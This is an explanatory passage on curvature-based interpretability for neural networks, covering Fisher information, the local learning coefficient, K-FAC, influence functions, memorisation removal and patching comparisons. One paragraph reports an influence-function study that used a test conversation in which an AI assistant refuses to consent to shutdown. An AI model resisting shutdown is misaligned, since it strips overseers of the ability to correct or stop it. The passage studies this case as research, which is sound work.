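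*On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) explains that SSD uses the empirical Fisher. An image that the network classifies correctly and confidently therefore contributes almost nothing to the score, even if the network has memorised it. Tests on language models give a better idea of whether such Fisher masks find the weights that store particular knowledge.

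### Fisher information across the layers of language models

In *Where to Adapt Matters* (October 2026), Pang, Sun and colleagues used Fisher information to study which layers to fine-tune. Training a model on mathematics or code often weakens its other abilities. When they fine-tuned each layer of Llama-3.2-1B separately on mathematics problems, some layers gave larger gains and others caused more damage.

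They then measured the mean empirical Fisher information of each layer on mathematics and on code, counting each transformer block as one layer. In the Llama models, the scores were generally high in the early layers, fell towards the later ones and rose again at the end. The pattern was broadly the same for both subjects, which suggests that the scores mostly reflect a layer's general sensitivity. The study has no reference dataset that could separate this from sensitivity to mathematics in particular.

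Fisher information motivated the method, but Pang and colleagues select layers by the cosine similarity between the vector entering a layer and the vector leaving it, choosing those where it is below 0.85. They use this measure because it requires only a forward pass over some prompts, while Fisher information requires a backward pass and target answers. Computing the similarity over 100 prompts took 2.8 seconds for a three-billion-parameter model.

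Layers that changed their input more tended to have more Fisher information. Across four models and two subjects, the rank correlation between a layer's input-output similarity and its Fisher score ranged from −0.76 to −0.91. The p-value reported for Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics, about 10⁻⁸, looks too small, because a correlation of −0.82 across that model's 16 layers gives about 10⁻⁴, though chance is still an unlikely explanation. Pang and colleagues also prove that a layer's Fisher score has a lower bound that rises as the similarity falls, but the bound includes a factor that varies from layer to layer, so it does not guarantee that layers with lower similarity have higher scores.

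Fine-tuning only the selected layers preserved more of the models' other abilities. On Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 65.8% when LoRA trained all layers. Accuracy on commonsense questions was 58.1%, close to the original model's 59.1%, compared with 43.8% when LoRA trained all layers. Some of the benefit comes from training fewer layers, regardless of which ones. On Llama-3.2-1B, commonsense accuracy was 25.8% with all layers trained, 27.1% with the same number of layers chosen at random, and 31.8% with the selected layers.

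These results support choosing layers by input–output similarity. They are only indirect evidence for choosing layers by Fisher score, because the main experiments do not include a model whose layers were chosen that way. The two rankings are close but not the same, and the layers on which they disagree could matter.

### Large changes, interactions and scale

The formula ½dᵀFd holds for small changes, but deleting a weight is often a large change. In the toy network the error is moderate. For setting b to zero, the formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.060 and the true value is 0.057. For setting a to zero, it predicts 0.24 and the true value is 0.32.

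The error becomes severe when the network is confident. Suppose a weight of 10 supplies the whole logit difference, so s = 10 and the probability of "Rome" is 0.99995. The Fisher information of this weight is only 0.000045, and the predicted effect of deleting it is 0.0023. The actual divergence is 0.69, about 300 times larger, because the probability of "Rome" falls from nearly 1 to 0.5. Attribution patching has the same saturation problem. Using the true Fisher instead of the empirical one reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a confident prediction has small gradients for every output the network is likely to produce.

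Scores based on the diagonal also ignore interactions between weights. In the toy network, raising both a and b by 0.1 changes s by 0.2 on the Colosseum prompt only, while raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes s by 0.2 on the Louvre prompt only. The diagonal predicts a KL divergence of 0.0012 in both cases. The full matrix gives 0.00045 for the first change and 0.0020 for the second, because the network is less certain about the Louvre, so the same change in s shifts its probabilities more. Interactions can matter even more when a researcher deletes a whole component, because thousands of weights then change together.

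A further difficulty is that the same function can have many sets of weights. Laurent Dinh and colleagues drew attention to this in 2017, in a paper on whether flat minima explain why networks generalise. Consider two weights on either side of a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

output = v · ReLU(u · x)

Multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But it makes the output a tenth as sensitive to a fixed change in u and ten times as sensitive to one in v, so the Fisher information of u falls by a factor of 100 and that of v rises by the same factor. If the two weights started with equal scores, v now scores 10,000 times as high as u. Dinh and colleagues used this kind of rescaling to make minima arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network computes.

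Transformers allow similar rescalings. A researcher can multiply a head's value matrix by 10 and divide its output matrix by 10, or do the same with its query and key matrices. Training settles on one scale, so the scores of real networks are not arbitrary, but they partly reflect details of training that have no effect on behaviour.

Multiplying the Fisher information by the squared weight solves this problem. In the example, u² rises by a factor of 100 and the Fisher information of u falls by the same factor, so the product stays the same. The diagonal can still be unreliable, because a head's value and output matrices can be rotated in opposite directions without changing the function. This mixes the individual weights and can change the total of these products. Scoring the deletion of a whole matrix with the full wᵀFw, which includes interactions between weights, avoids both problems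 but still assumes that the quadratic formula is accurate.

### Beyond second derivatives

At some minima, the quadratic formula cannot show whether moving in certain directions affects the loss, however small the change. If the loss near a minimum is u⁴, its second derivative at u = 0 is zero, just as it would be if u had no effect. A minimum with such directions is called degenerate. Large networks have many degenerate minima, including those on the curves along which u and v above can be scaled in opposite directions without changing the output.

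The local learning coefficient measures how fast the loss rises without relying on second derivatives. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with degenerate models. Let V(t) be the volume of weight settings near the minimum at which the loss is less than t above its lowest value. The coefficient is

λ = −log₂[V(t/2) / V(t)]

in the limit of small t. If the loss is u², the condition is that u lies between −√t and √t. Halving t shrinks this range by a factor of √2, so λ = ½. If the loss is u⁴, the range shrinks by only the fourth root of 2 and λ = ¼. For a direction with no effect, λ = 0. The coefficient therefore separates two cases that the Hessian treats alike.

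The coefficient λ also does not reflect some differences that the Hessian captures. For a loss of 100u², λ is again ½, because multiplying the loss by a constant does not change the factor by which the range of u shrinks when the permitted loss is halved. The coefficient is therefore independent of the scale of the weights, so the objection about rescaling does not apply to it. But it measures something closer to complexity than to sensitivity: how many extra bits it takes to specify the weights when the permitted loss is halved.

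Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the local learning coefficient to score single components. Their procedure takes random steps in one head's weights while all other weights stay fixed. The steps are biased towards weights that give low loss and are close to the trained values. The score is proportional to the average increase in loss, relative to the trained weights, over these steps. Computing the loss on a second dataset makes the score specific to that kind of text, much as comparing Fisher information on two datasets does.

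They applied it to a transformer with three million weights, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP blocks. Heads with the same function had coefficients that followed similar curves during training, and automatic clustering of the curves recovered the types that the researchers had assigned by examining what each head did. At the end of training, induction heads had low coefficients and heads that had memorised many common token sequences had high ones. In the second layer, the coefficient rose with the number of sequences memorised. A head with a low coefficient can still be important, because an induction head can matter a great deal while following a simple rule.

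The earlier example of induction heads being especially sensitive on computer code comes from this study. The two induction heads had almost equal coefficients on the general training data, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues ablated each head and found that the one with the higher coefficient on code was more involved in repeated patterns of punctuation and special characters.

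Simpler measures showed much of the same structure. By the end of training, the heads' ranking by coefficient was close to that by resample ablation and similar to that by the sum of the Hessian's diagonal. The coefficient was more useful for following the heads through training, where the Hessian's curves were noisier and harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues computed the Fisher version of this sum only for the whole network, where it resembled the Hessian's but was noisier.

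The estimates assume that the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is hard to check and probably false during training. They also depend on several settings that need tuning, and nobody knows the true coefficients of a transformer. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the heads more than the estimated values. The term that keeps the random steps close to the trained weights measures distance in the weights' own units, so the practical estimate loses some of the theory's independence from scale.

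Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Structural Inference* by asking how a head's score responds when the training data shifts slightly, for instance towards code or legal text. They call this response a susceptibility. For a single token, it depends on whether changes to the head that raise the overall loss also make that token less likely. If they do, the head supports the prediction, and if they make the token more likely, the head works against it. Fisher information cannot make this distinction, because squaring the gradients removes their sign.

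In the same small architecture, patterns in these responses separated the induction heads from the heads that memorise sequences, without anyone labelling the heads beforehand. But a single pattern common to the heads explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the signal distinguishing one head from another was faint.

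## K-FAC and the directions of high and low curvature

Diagonal Fisher scores ignore interactions between weights, while the full Fisher matrix is too large to store. K-FAC is a compromise that approximates the interactions between weights in the same layer by combining two much smaller matrices. One describes the layer's inputs, and the other describes how the network's predictions respond to the layer's outputs. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced the method in 2015 to speed up training, and researchers have since used it to look for the weights behind memorised text.

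### Two small matrices in place of a large one

Take a linear layer with weight matrix W, which turns an input vector a into an output vector s = Wa. Let g be the gradient of log p(y) with respect to s, where y is an output sampled from the network's own predictions. The weight in row i and column j multiplies a_j and adds the result to s_i, so its gradient is g_i a_j. For the whole matrix, the gradient is the outer product

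gradient for W = g aᵀ

The Fisher information for a pair of weights is the average product of their gradients. For the weights in positions (i, j) and (k, l), this is

F = E[g_i a_j · g_k a_l] = E[(g_i g_k)(a_j a_l)]

where E means the average over prompts and sampled outputs. K-FAC replaces the average of this product with the product of two averages:

F ≈ E[g_i g_k] · E[a_j a_l]

K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix for the whole layer as F ≈ G ⊗ A, where G = E[g gᵀ] and A = E[a aᵀ]. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.

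A weight matrix of 4,096 by 11,008, a typical size in a seven-billion-parameter model, has about 45 million weights. Its part of the Fisher matrix has the square of that number of entries, about 2 × 10¹⁵. G has 4,096² entries and A has 11,008², a total of about 138 million, or about three times the number of weights. Software can do the necessary calculations with G and A separately, so it never has to build the large matrix.

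Estimating the two matrices takes forward and backward passes over a sample of data. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) reports estimating them for eight image-classification tasks in about four minutes, with 128 images per task and one sampled output per image. In the paper's application, using more than 128 to 256 images brought little improvement.

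### Directions in a weight matrix

K-FAC also makes it practical to find the directions in which a weight matrix has high or low curvature. Let v be a unit eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and let u be a unit eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ. Then μ is the average squared size of the inputs along v, and λ is the average squared sensitivity of the predictions to a change in the layer's output along u. The outer product u vᵀ has the same shape as W and is an eigenvector of the K-FAC approximation, with eigenvalue λμ.

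Adding εuvᵀ to W, where ε is small, changes the layer's output by ε(v·a)u, so the output moves along u in proportion to the input's component along v. The predicted KL divergence is ½ε²λμ, so the direction uvᵀ has high curvature if the inputs often vary along v and the predictions are sensitive to changes in the output along u.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with

A = [[5, 4], [4, 5]] and G = [[2, 0], [0, 0.5]]

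The inputs usually rise and fall together, so A has an eigenvalue of 9 for their sum and 1 for their difference. The layer has four curvature directions:

| What the direction reads | Where it writes | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the inputs | First output | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| Sum of the inputs | Second output | 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Difference of the inputs | First output | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Difference of the inputs | Second output | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

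The diagonal gives both weights leading to the first output the same score, 5 × 2 = 10. It doesn't show that moving them together affects the predictions nine times as much as moving them in opposite directions.

Each direction usually involves every weight in the matrix, so it is not a component in the way a head or neuron is. Researchers can still use the directions to score the whole matrix. Any W is the sum of its directions, each multiplied by a coefficient C = uᵀWv, so the predicted effect of deleting the matrix is half the sum of C²λμ over all directions.

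### Where the approximation fails

K-FAC assumes that the size of a layer's inputs is unrelated to the size of the gradients at its output. Suppose a layer has a single weight, with input a and output gradient g. On half the prompts a = 1 and g = 0, and on the other half a = 0 and g = 1. The weight's gradient, a × g, is always zero, so its true Fisher information is 0. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of g² and gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

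Underestimation matters more for specialised weights. If a and g are both 1 on 1% of prompts and both 0 on the rest, the true value is 0.01, but K-FAC gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is a hundred times too small. A weight that a network uses only on rare inputs can therefore look much less important than it is, even when importance is averaged over all prompts.

K-FAC also ignores interactions between layers. Suppose a network's output is uvx, where x is the input and u and v are weights in successive layers, both equal to 1. Raising u by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.1 changes the product uv only to 0.99, while raising both by 0.1 changes it to 1.21. K-FAC predicts the same KL divergence in both cases.

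A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so the gradient for a prompt is a sum of g aᵀ over positions, and contributions from different positions can reinforce or cancel. If two positions contribute +1 and −1 to a weight's gradient, the total is zero and so is its square, but treating the positions as separate examples gives a sum of squares of 2. In 2023, Runa Eschenhagen and colleagues described two versions of K-FAC for shared weights, one that treats each position as a separate example and one that combines the positions first.

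Researchers can compute K-FAC for attention layers, because the query, key, value and output matrices are all linear layers, but many studies of language models apply it only to MLP blocks. Those studies cannot show whether a behaviour depends on attention weights. Dangel and colleagues leave both attention and shared weights out of their tutorial, and they warn that K-FAC is difficult to implement without errors. Porrello and colleagues used K-FAC on attention layers as a penalty during fine-tuning, and accuracy after combining several tasks rose from 80.4% to 84.3% in one vision model. This shows that the approximation is useful for attention layers, but not that it is accurate enough to rank attention heads.

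EK-FAC, which Thomas George and colleagues introduced in 2018, corrects some of the error from the independence assumption. It keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one from data, as

curvature along u vᵀ = E[(u·g)² (v·a)²]

instead of multiplying two separate averages. For the weight that is active on 1% of prompts, this gives the correct value of 0.01. The cost is one extra number per weight, or 45 million for the matrix above. In effect, EK-FAC is a diagonal Fisher matrix computed along better-chosen directions. The directions themselves still come from K-FAC, so they may not be the true eigenvectors, and the method still ignores interactions between layers.

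### Tracing the influence of training data through the layers

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC to ask which training sequences contribute most to a language model's output. An influence function estimates how some measure f, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, would change if developers gave one training sequence more weight. The estimate is proportional to

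−(gradient of f)ᵀ (F + cI)⁻¹ (gradient of the loss on the sequence)

where c is a small positive constant that keeps the calculation stable. Because the formula divides by curvature, it gives more weight to flat directions. Training can move the weights a long way in these directions without disturbing the network's other predictions.

Earlier methods solved for this inverse iteratively, sometimes over thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC gave similar accuracy in far less time, which allowed Grosse and colleagues to study models with up to 52 billion parameters. They judged accuracy by how well the estimates matched the effect of adjusting the trained network towards one sequence while keeping its weights and predictions close to their current values. This test is less demanding than predicting the effect of retraining a network from scratch,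 which earlier researchers had found influence functions do poorly.

EK-FAC treats layers as independent, so the influence of a sequence is the sum of separate contributions from each layer. On average, these contributions were spread about evenly across the network. Sequences that were influential through the lowest and highest layers tended to share particular words with the text under study, while those influential through the middle layers were related to it more abstractly.

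One test case was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the conversation but were otherwise barely related to it. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction passage in which a computer is reluctant to part from its human crew.

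This method estimates which layers' weights a training sequence would change in a way that affects the answer, which is different from finding which components produce an answer on a particular prompt. It comes closer to addressing where a network stores what it learns, but it does not reconstruct the training history. Grosse and colleagues also included only MLP weights, searched only part of the training data, and studied models before fine-tuning.

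*Usable XAI* (2024) reimplemented the method for four models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion parameters. It gave a fine-tuned model the first three sentences of a training text and tested whether the influence scores traced the model's continuation back to that text.

*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) uses the layer-by-layer scores for activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by shifting its activations while it runs. Steering methods usually learn the shift from a set of examples, weighting each one equally. Dixon and colleagues gave more weight, separately at each layer, to the examples with the most influence on the concept. They report better results than existing methods of the same type at reducing toxic text, introducing chosen objects and making answers more truthful. Their method standardises the scores within each layer, which removes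 overall differences between layers, so it can show which examples matter at a layer but not which layer matters most.

### Removing memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used K-FAC to separate the weights used to recite memorised text from those that support more general abilities. They studied the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of language models whose training data is public, so they could check what the models had memorised.

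They collected 1,000 training passages that the seven-billion-parameter model could recite, meaning that it predicted each of the next 48 tokens correctly when given 64 tokens of the passage. They used half of these passages to choose the settings of the edit and the other half to test it. They also tested the edit on 512 historical quotations, for which the model had to produce the last eight tokens.

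To estimate K-FAC, they ran the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text. They then compared how strongly memorised and other text activated the input side of different directions. At the MLP input in layer 22, memorised text had 23.1% more activation than other text along the flattest half of the directions, while other text had 26% more than memorised text along the steepest tenth.

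The edit removes the flat directions from selected weight matrices:

1. Find the eigenvectors of G and A, and write W as a sum of directions u vᵀ, each with its coefficient C.
2. Rank the directions by λμ, which Merullo and colleagues call their curvature mass.
3. Keep directions from the top of the ranking until they account for a chosen share of the total.
4. Set the coefficients of the remaining directions to zero.

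In the earlier example, the total curvature is 25. With a threshold of 60%, the edit would keep only the first direction, because it accounts for 18/25 = 72% of the total.

Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to layers 23, 24 and 25 of the larger model, with a threshold of 60%. An MLP block in OLMo-2 has two matrices that read from the residual stream, and the output of one controls how much of the other's output passes through. The edit changed both matrices but not the one that writes back to the stream.

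They compared K-FAC with two alternatives. BalancedSubnet is given examples of text to forget and text to keep, and learns from them which individual weights to switch off. Like K-FAC, singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one directions, but it ranks them by how much they contribute to the matrix, so it needs no data. Perplexity in the table below measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

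| Edit to the larger model | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The quotations are the more informative test because no method was tuned on them. BalancedSubnet removed most of the training passages but left 60% of the quotations intact, while K-FAC removed most of both. After BalancedSubnet, the model also tended to produce nonsense in place of the memorised text, often repeating the word "measure".

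However, the K-FAC edit raised perplexity by 20% and changed the ranking of the most likely next tokens more than BalancedSubnet did. Some memorised text also survived. The edited model could still continue the opening of the United States Constitution, but not the witches' chant from *Macbeth*. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompts, the average length of text that the edited model reproduced verbatim rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim that the edit removes memories completely, and they expect that further training could bring some back.

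### What else the edit removes

The edited model lost much more accuracy on some kinds of task than on others.

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text provided | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit also damaged arithmetic, which is more surprising than the loss of memorised facts. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one case the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy on difficult computer-science questions hardly changed (26.1% to 26.3%), but accuracy on mathematics questions from the same benchmark fell from 23.4% to 15.8%.

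Results on a benchmark of 27 reasoning tasks follow a similar pattern. The edited model did better on five, the same on four and worse on 18, but most of the losses were small. The two largest were in multi-step arithmetic, from 29.2% to 11.6%, and counting objects, from 62.4% to 39.6%. A task that involved following directions also fell by 8.4 percentage points, so the edit harmed some of what might count as reasoning.

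The edit preserved common facts better than rare ones. Accuracy on relations that appear often in training data, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original. This suggests the edit removes knowledge that few training examples use, whether or not the model learned it word for word.

Before the edit, the fragile tasks also depended more on flat directions. In the edited layers, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions about 1.6 times as strongly as questions with a source text did. Arithmetic problems resembled memorised text in this respect. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many arithmetic facts, or that it may calculate with precise mechanisms it rarely uses for anything else. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations,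 so damage from the edit does not prove that a model was reciting an answer.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Earlier researchers had found that memorised examples have high curvature. This is compatible with the result that memorised text depends on flat directions, because those directions are flat when curvature is averaged over all the training examples. Suppose a network has 1,000 training examples. One direction in weight space affects a general skill and has a curvature of 1 on every example. Another affects a single memorised passage and has a curvature of 100 on that passage and 0 on all the others. The average curvature is 1 in the first direction and 0.1 in the second.

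| Direction | Curvature on the memorised passage | Average over 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| General skill | 1 | 1 |
| Memorised passage | 100 | 0.1 |

The second direction is a hundred times as sharp as the first on the memorised passage, but only a tenth as sharp over the whole dataset. A network can memorise many passages, each with its own sharp direction, and all of these directions will look flat on average. Fisher curvature is never negative, so averaging can only dilute them, although Merullo and colleagues write that they largely cancel out.

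K-FAC's independence assumption may exaggerate the effect. Suppose the squared input and the squared gradient along the second direction are both 10 on the memorised passage and zero elsewhere. The true average curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1, but K-FAC multiplies the two separate averages, each 0.01, and gets 0.0001. The edit uses plain K-FAC rather than EK-FAC, so it may rank narrowly used directions even lower than their true curvature would. That could help remove memorised text, but it would also risk removing useful specialised mechanisms.

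The network may therefore use a flat direction rarely or not at all. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the study, acknowledges that the edit can be heavy-handed and may miss some memorised examples.

Recent work on image generators supports the link between memorisation and high curvature for individual examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that curvature on training images rises as a model begins to memorise them, and that at this point the images it copies have higher curvature than those it does not. But curvature could not predict how often the model would copy each image. Like the language-model results, these findings are better evidence about memorisation in general than about any single memory.

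Some of the earlier studies measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the input rather than the weights. Merullo and colleagues consider this difference unimportant for their argument about sharpness, but it matters for localisation because one cannot tell from curvature in the input which weights to edit.

### How much of the result depends on curvature

SVD performed about as well as K-FAC, which makes it less clear that the edit needs curvature. In the larger language model, SVD removed slightly more of the training passages than K-FAC did and slightly fewer of the quotations, and it left the model with lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the largest directions of a weight matrix may line up with the main directions of its inputs, in which case SVD would keep many of the same directions as K-FAC, but they did not test this directly.

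K-FAC had a clearer advantage in the smaller language model, where 27.7% of the quotations remained memorised after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit, at similar perplexity. K-FAC also did better in a vision transformer trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The network could learn these labels only by memorising them, so this experiment separates memorised from general knowledge more cleanly.

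| Edit to the vision transformer | Random labels reproduced | True labels given for the same images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

After the K-FAC edit, the network gave most of the mislabelled images their true labels, although those images had only wrong labels in the training data. The separation between steep and flat directions depended on how the network was trained, and was generally stronger with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

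A second limitation is that choosing the layers required examples of memorised text, although K-FAC itself does not. Merullo and colleagues tried the edit on different combinations of layers and measured how much memorised text remained. They chose layers 23 to 25 because the edit worked best there, so the choice is not independent evidence that the model stores memorised text in those layers. The best SVD edit changed only layer 21 and did about as well. Goodfire claims only that memorised passages share a region of the curvature spectrum, not that memorisation occupies a particular layer.

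Ranking directions by λμ is also questionable, because λμ leaves out the size of each direction's coefficient in W, just as Fisher information alone leaves out the size of a weight. Suppose W in the earlier example has a coefficient of 0.1 for the steepest direction and 3 for the flattest. The edit would remove the flattest direction first, although deleting it should do 25 times as much damage as deleting the steepest (½C²λμ is 2.25 for the flattest and 0.09 for the steepest).

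*K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, an independent project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, is meant to compare the original ranking with one based on C²λμ in the smaller OLMo-2 model. The results it lists are expected values from the original paper, not new measurements. No independent replication with measured results seems to have appeared, so the main findings depend on one team's experiments with two sizes of one language model and a set of vision transformers.

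Even if flat directions separate memorised from general knowledge, K-FAC may not be good at finding individual mechanisms. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* describes an unreviewed Goodfire experiment that tested this on 20 small networks. Another method had already split their weights into rank-one pieces, and the task was to group the pieces that belonged to the same known mechanism. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, grouping by K-FAC similarity scored 0.25, compared with 0.99 for grouping pieces that were active together, though K-FAC scored 0.80 on one family of networks. The experiment does not test the edit, because Mayner grouped pieces that a different method had found, but it suggests that similar curvature is weak evidence of a shared function.

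### Confining a change to one task

Porrello and colleagues use K-FAC to control which inputs a change in the weights affects. They study task arithmetic, in which developers fine-tune a model separately on several tasks and record each resulting change in its weights, called a task vector. Adding all the task vectors to the original model should give it all the skills, but in practice the vectors interfere with each other.

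Let τ be the vector for a new task. If its effect on the network is roughly linear, the average squared change it causes in the outputs for an older task is

drift = τᵀ M τ

where M is a curvature matrix computed on the older task's inputs. M is the Gauss–Newton matrix for squared error, so it measures changes in the outputs themselves instead of changes in probabilities. Porrello and colleagues approximate it with K-FAC and penalise the drift while training the new task. Developers can then share G and A instead of their data, which may be private.

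The experiments also show how much K-FAC improves on a diagonal approximation. The table gives the average accuracy on eight image-classification tasks after adding all the task vectors, for three sizes of the same kind of vision model. Porrello and colleagues fine-tuned a linear approximation of each model, for which the drift formula is exact.

| Penalty during fine-tuning | Small | Medium | Large |
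|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Diagonal curvature | 80.1% | 82.9% | 87.9% |
| K-FAC | 85.8% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| Drift measured on the other tasks' data | 85.0% | 88.2% | 90.9% |

K-FAC did about as well as using the other tasks' data, and better than the diagonal approximation at every size. Interactions between weights in the same layer therefore matter for predicting how changing the weights will affect other tasks. K-FAC was less successful on six language tasks, where it reached 78.7%, compared with 76.9% without a penalty and 81.3% with the other tasks' data.

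Porrello and colleagues then tested what they call task localisation. They measured how much each task vector changed the network's outputs on inputs from its own task and from the others. With the K-FAC penalty, the change was close to zero for inputs from other tasks. Without it, the two groups of inputs were much harder to tell apart.

The test shows that a task vector is localised by input, meaning that it affects the network only on its own kind of image. The vector may still involve weights in every layer, so the test does not localise it to particular components. Training also created this separation, because the penalty directly discouraged changes on the other tasks. K-FAC can therefore help to keep a behaviour separate during training, even when it cannot show where a behaviour is located in an existing network.

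## Where patching and curvature give different answers

Activation patching and Fisher information can rank the same two parts of a network in opposite orders without an error in either calculation. Take a small network whose logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" is

z = u·a + v·b

where a and b are activations, and u = 2 and v = 0.1 are the weights that multiply them. On the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) a is +1, and on the Louvre prompt (the corrupted run) it is −1. The other activation, b, is 3 on both prompts. The logit difference is therefore 2.3 in the clean run and −1.7 in the corrupted run.

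Copying the clean value of a into the corrupted run raises z from −1.7 to 2.3, which fully restores the behaviour. Copying b changes nothing. If "Rome" and "Paris" are the only possible answers and p is the probability of "Rome", the Fisher information of u is the average of p(1 − p)a² over the two prompts, and that of v is the average of p(1 − p)b².

| Score | u, which reads a | v, which reads b |
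|---|---|---|
| Patching score of the activation | 1 | 0 |
| Fisher information of the weight | 0.107 | 0.960 |
| Squared weight × Fisher information | 0.427 | 0.0096 |

The Fisher information for v is nine times that for u because b² is nine times a². Multiplying by the squared weight reverses the order, but whether this matches patching depends on the numbers. If b were 30 on both prompts, v would contribute 3 to every logit difference, and the adjusted scores would be 0.41 for u and 0.91 for v, though patching b would still have no effect. The adjusted score reflects the size of a weight's contribution, even when that contribution is the same on both prompts.

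Raising u makes the network more confident on both prompts. The table uses b = 3 again and compares the effect of patching a with the effect of deleting u, giving the latter both as predicted from the Fisher information and as calculated exactly.

| u | Change in z from patching a | Fisher information of u | Predicted KL divergence from deleting u | Actual KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.107 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
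| 5 | 10 | 0.0069 | 0.087 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.000047 | 0.0024 | 0.70 |

As u rises from 2 to 10, the patching effect grows fivefold while the Fisher information of u falls by a factor of more than 2,000. The Fisher information of v falls by the same factor, although neither v nor b has changed. Low Fisher information on a set of prompts may therefore mean only that the network assigns high probability to its answers.

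### Why the rankings differ

Patching depends on a contrast between inputs, while Fisher information averages squared gradients over them. This average is uncentred, as *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2023) notes of the empirical Fisher, because the mean gradient is not subtracted before squaring. In the example, the derivative of z with respect to v is 3 on both prompts, while the derivative with respect to u is +1 on the first and −1 on the second. Subtracting the mean of each derivative would leave 0 for v, which matches the patching result.

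Subtracting the mean does not always work, however. If the researcher scored the right answer minus the wrong one, the derivatives on the Louvre prompt would change sign. The derivative for u would then be the same on both prompts, and v would rank first again.

Patching can also give a head a high score for passing on a signal that other weights produced, whereas changing the head's own weights tests how the output depends on the way the head processes its input.

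Small changes miss the effect of deleting u in a confident network, but large changes can trigger self-repair. Suppose a backup head becomes active only when a name mover head fails. Patching the name mover may then have no effect, because the backup takes over. A slight change to the name mover's weights leaves the backup inactive and still shifts the output, so curvature would identify a head that patching misses.

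Curvature can also improve estimates of large patches if researchers measure it in the activations instead of the weights. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to attribution patching, and argues that existing curvature methods do not show when patching estimates at internal activations are reliable. In the worked example with u = 2, patching the corrupted value of a into the clean run lowers the probability of "Rome" by 0.75. The gradient alone predicts a fall of 0.33, and adding the second-order term changes the prediction to 0.87, which is closer.

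Patching usually scores components, while K-FAC finds directions that can involve every weight in a matrix. A head may have a few directions of high curvature and many of low curvature, so we need to combine them into one score before comparing it with the head's patching score. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) try to connect the two views by splitting weights and activations together, so that each piece of a weight matrix corresponds to features it reads or writes. They demonstrate this on Qwen-3-8B and observe that most existing methods study weights and activations separately.

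### Patching activations and weights for the same behaviour

No published study seems to have run activation patching and K-FAC on the same behaviour in the same network. The closest comparisons keep some of these factors the same but change others.

In March 2025, Hanna and colleagues knew of no counterpart to activation patching for weights. Sun and colleagues have since compared patching activations with patching weights. On the same prompt, they copied either one component's activation or its weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. They then measured how far each change moved an intermediate activation towards a direction associated with following the instruction. Both changes are large, so the comparison isolates the difference between activations and weights.

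When Llama-3.2-3B was told to answer in capital letters, activation patching tended to rank attention heads in the middle layers highest, while weight patching favoured MLP neurons in the early layers, and the two rankings overlapped little. Ablating a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads in the base model recovered little of it, whereas restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons help create the signal and the heads gather and route it, so they do not see the low overlap as inconsistent.

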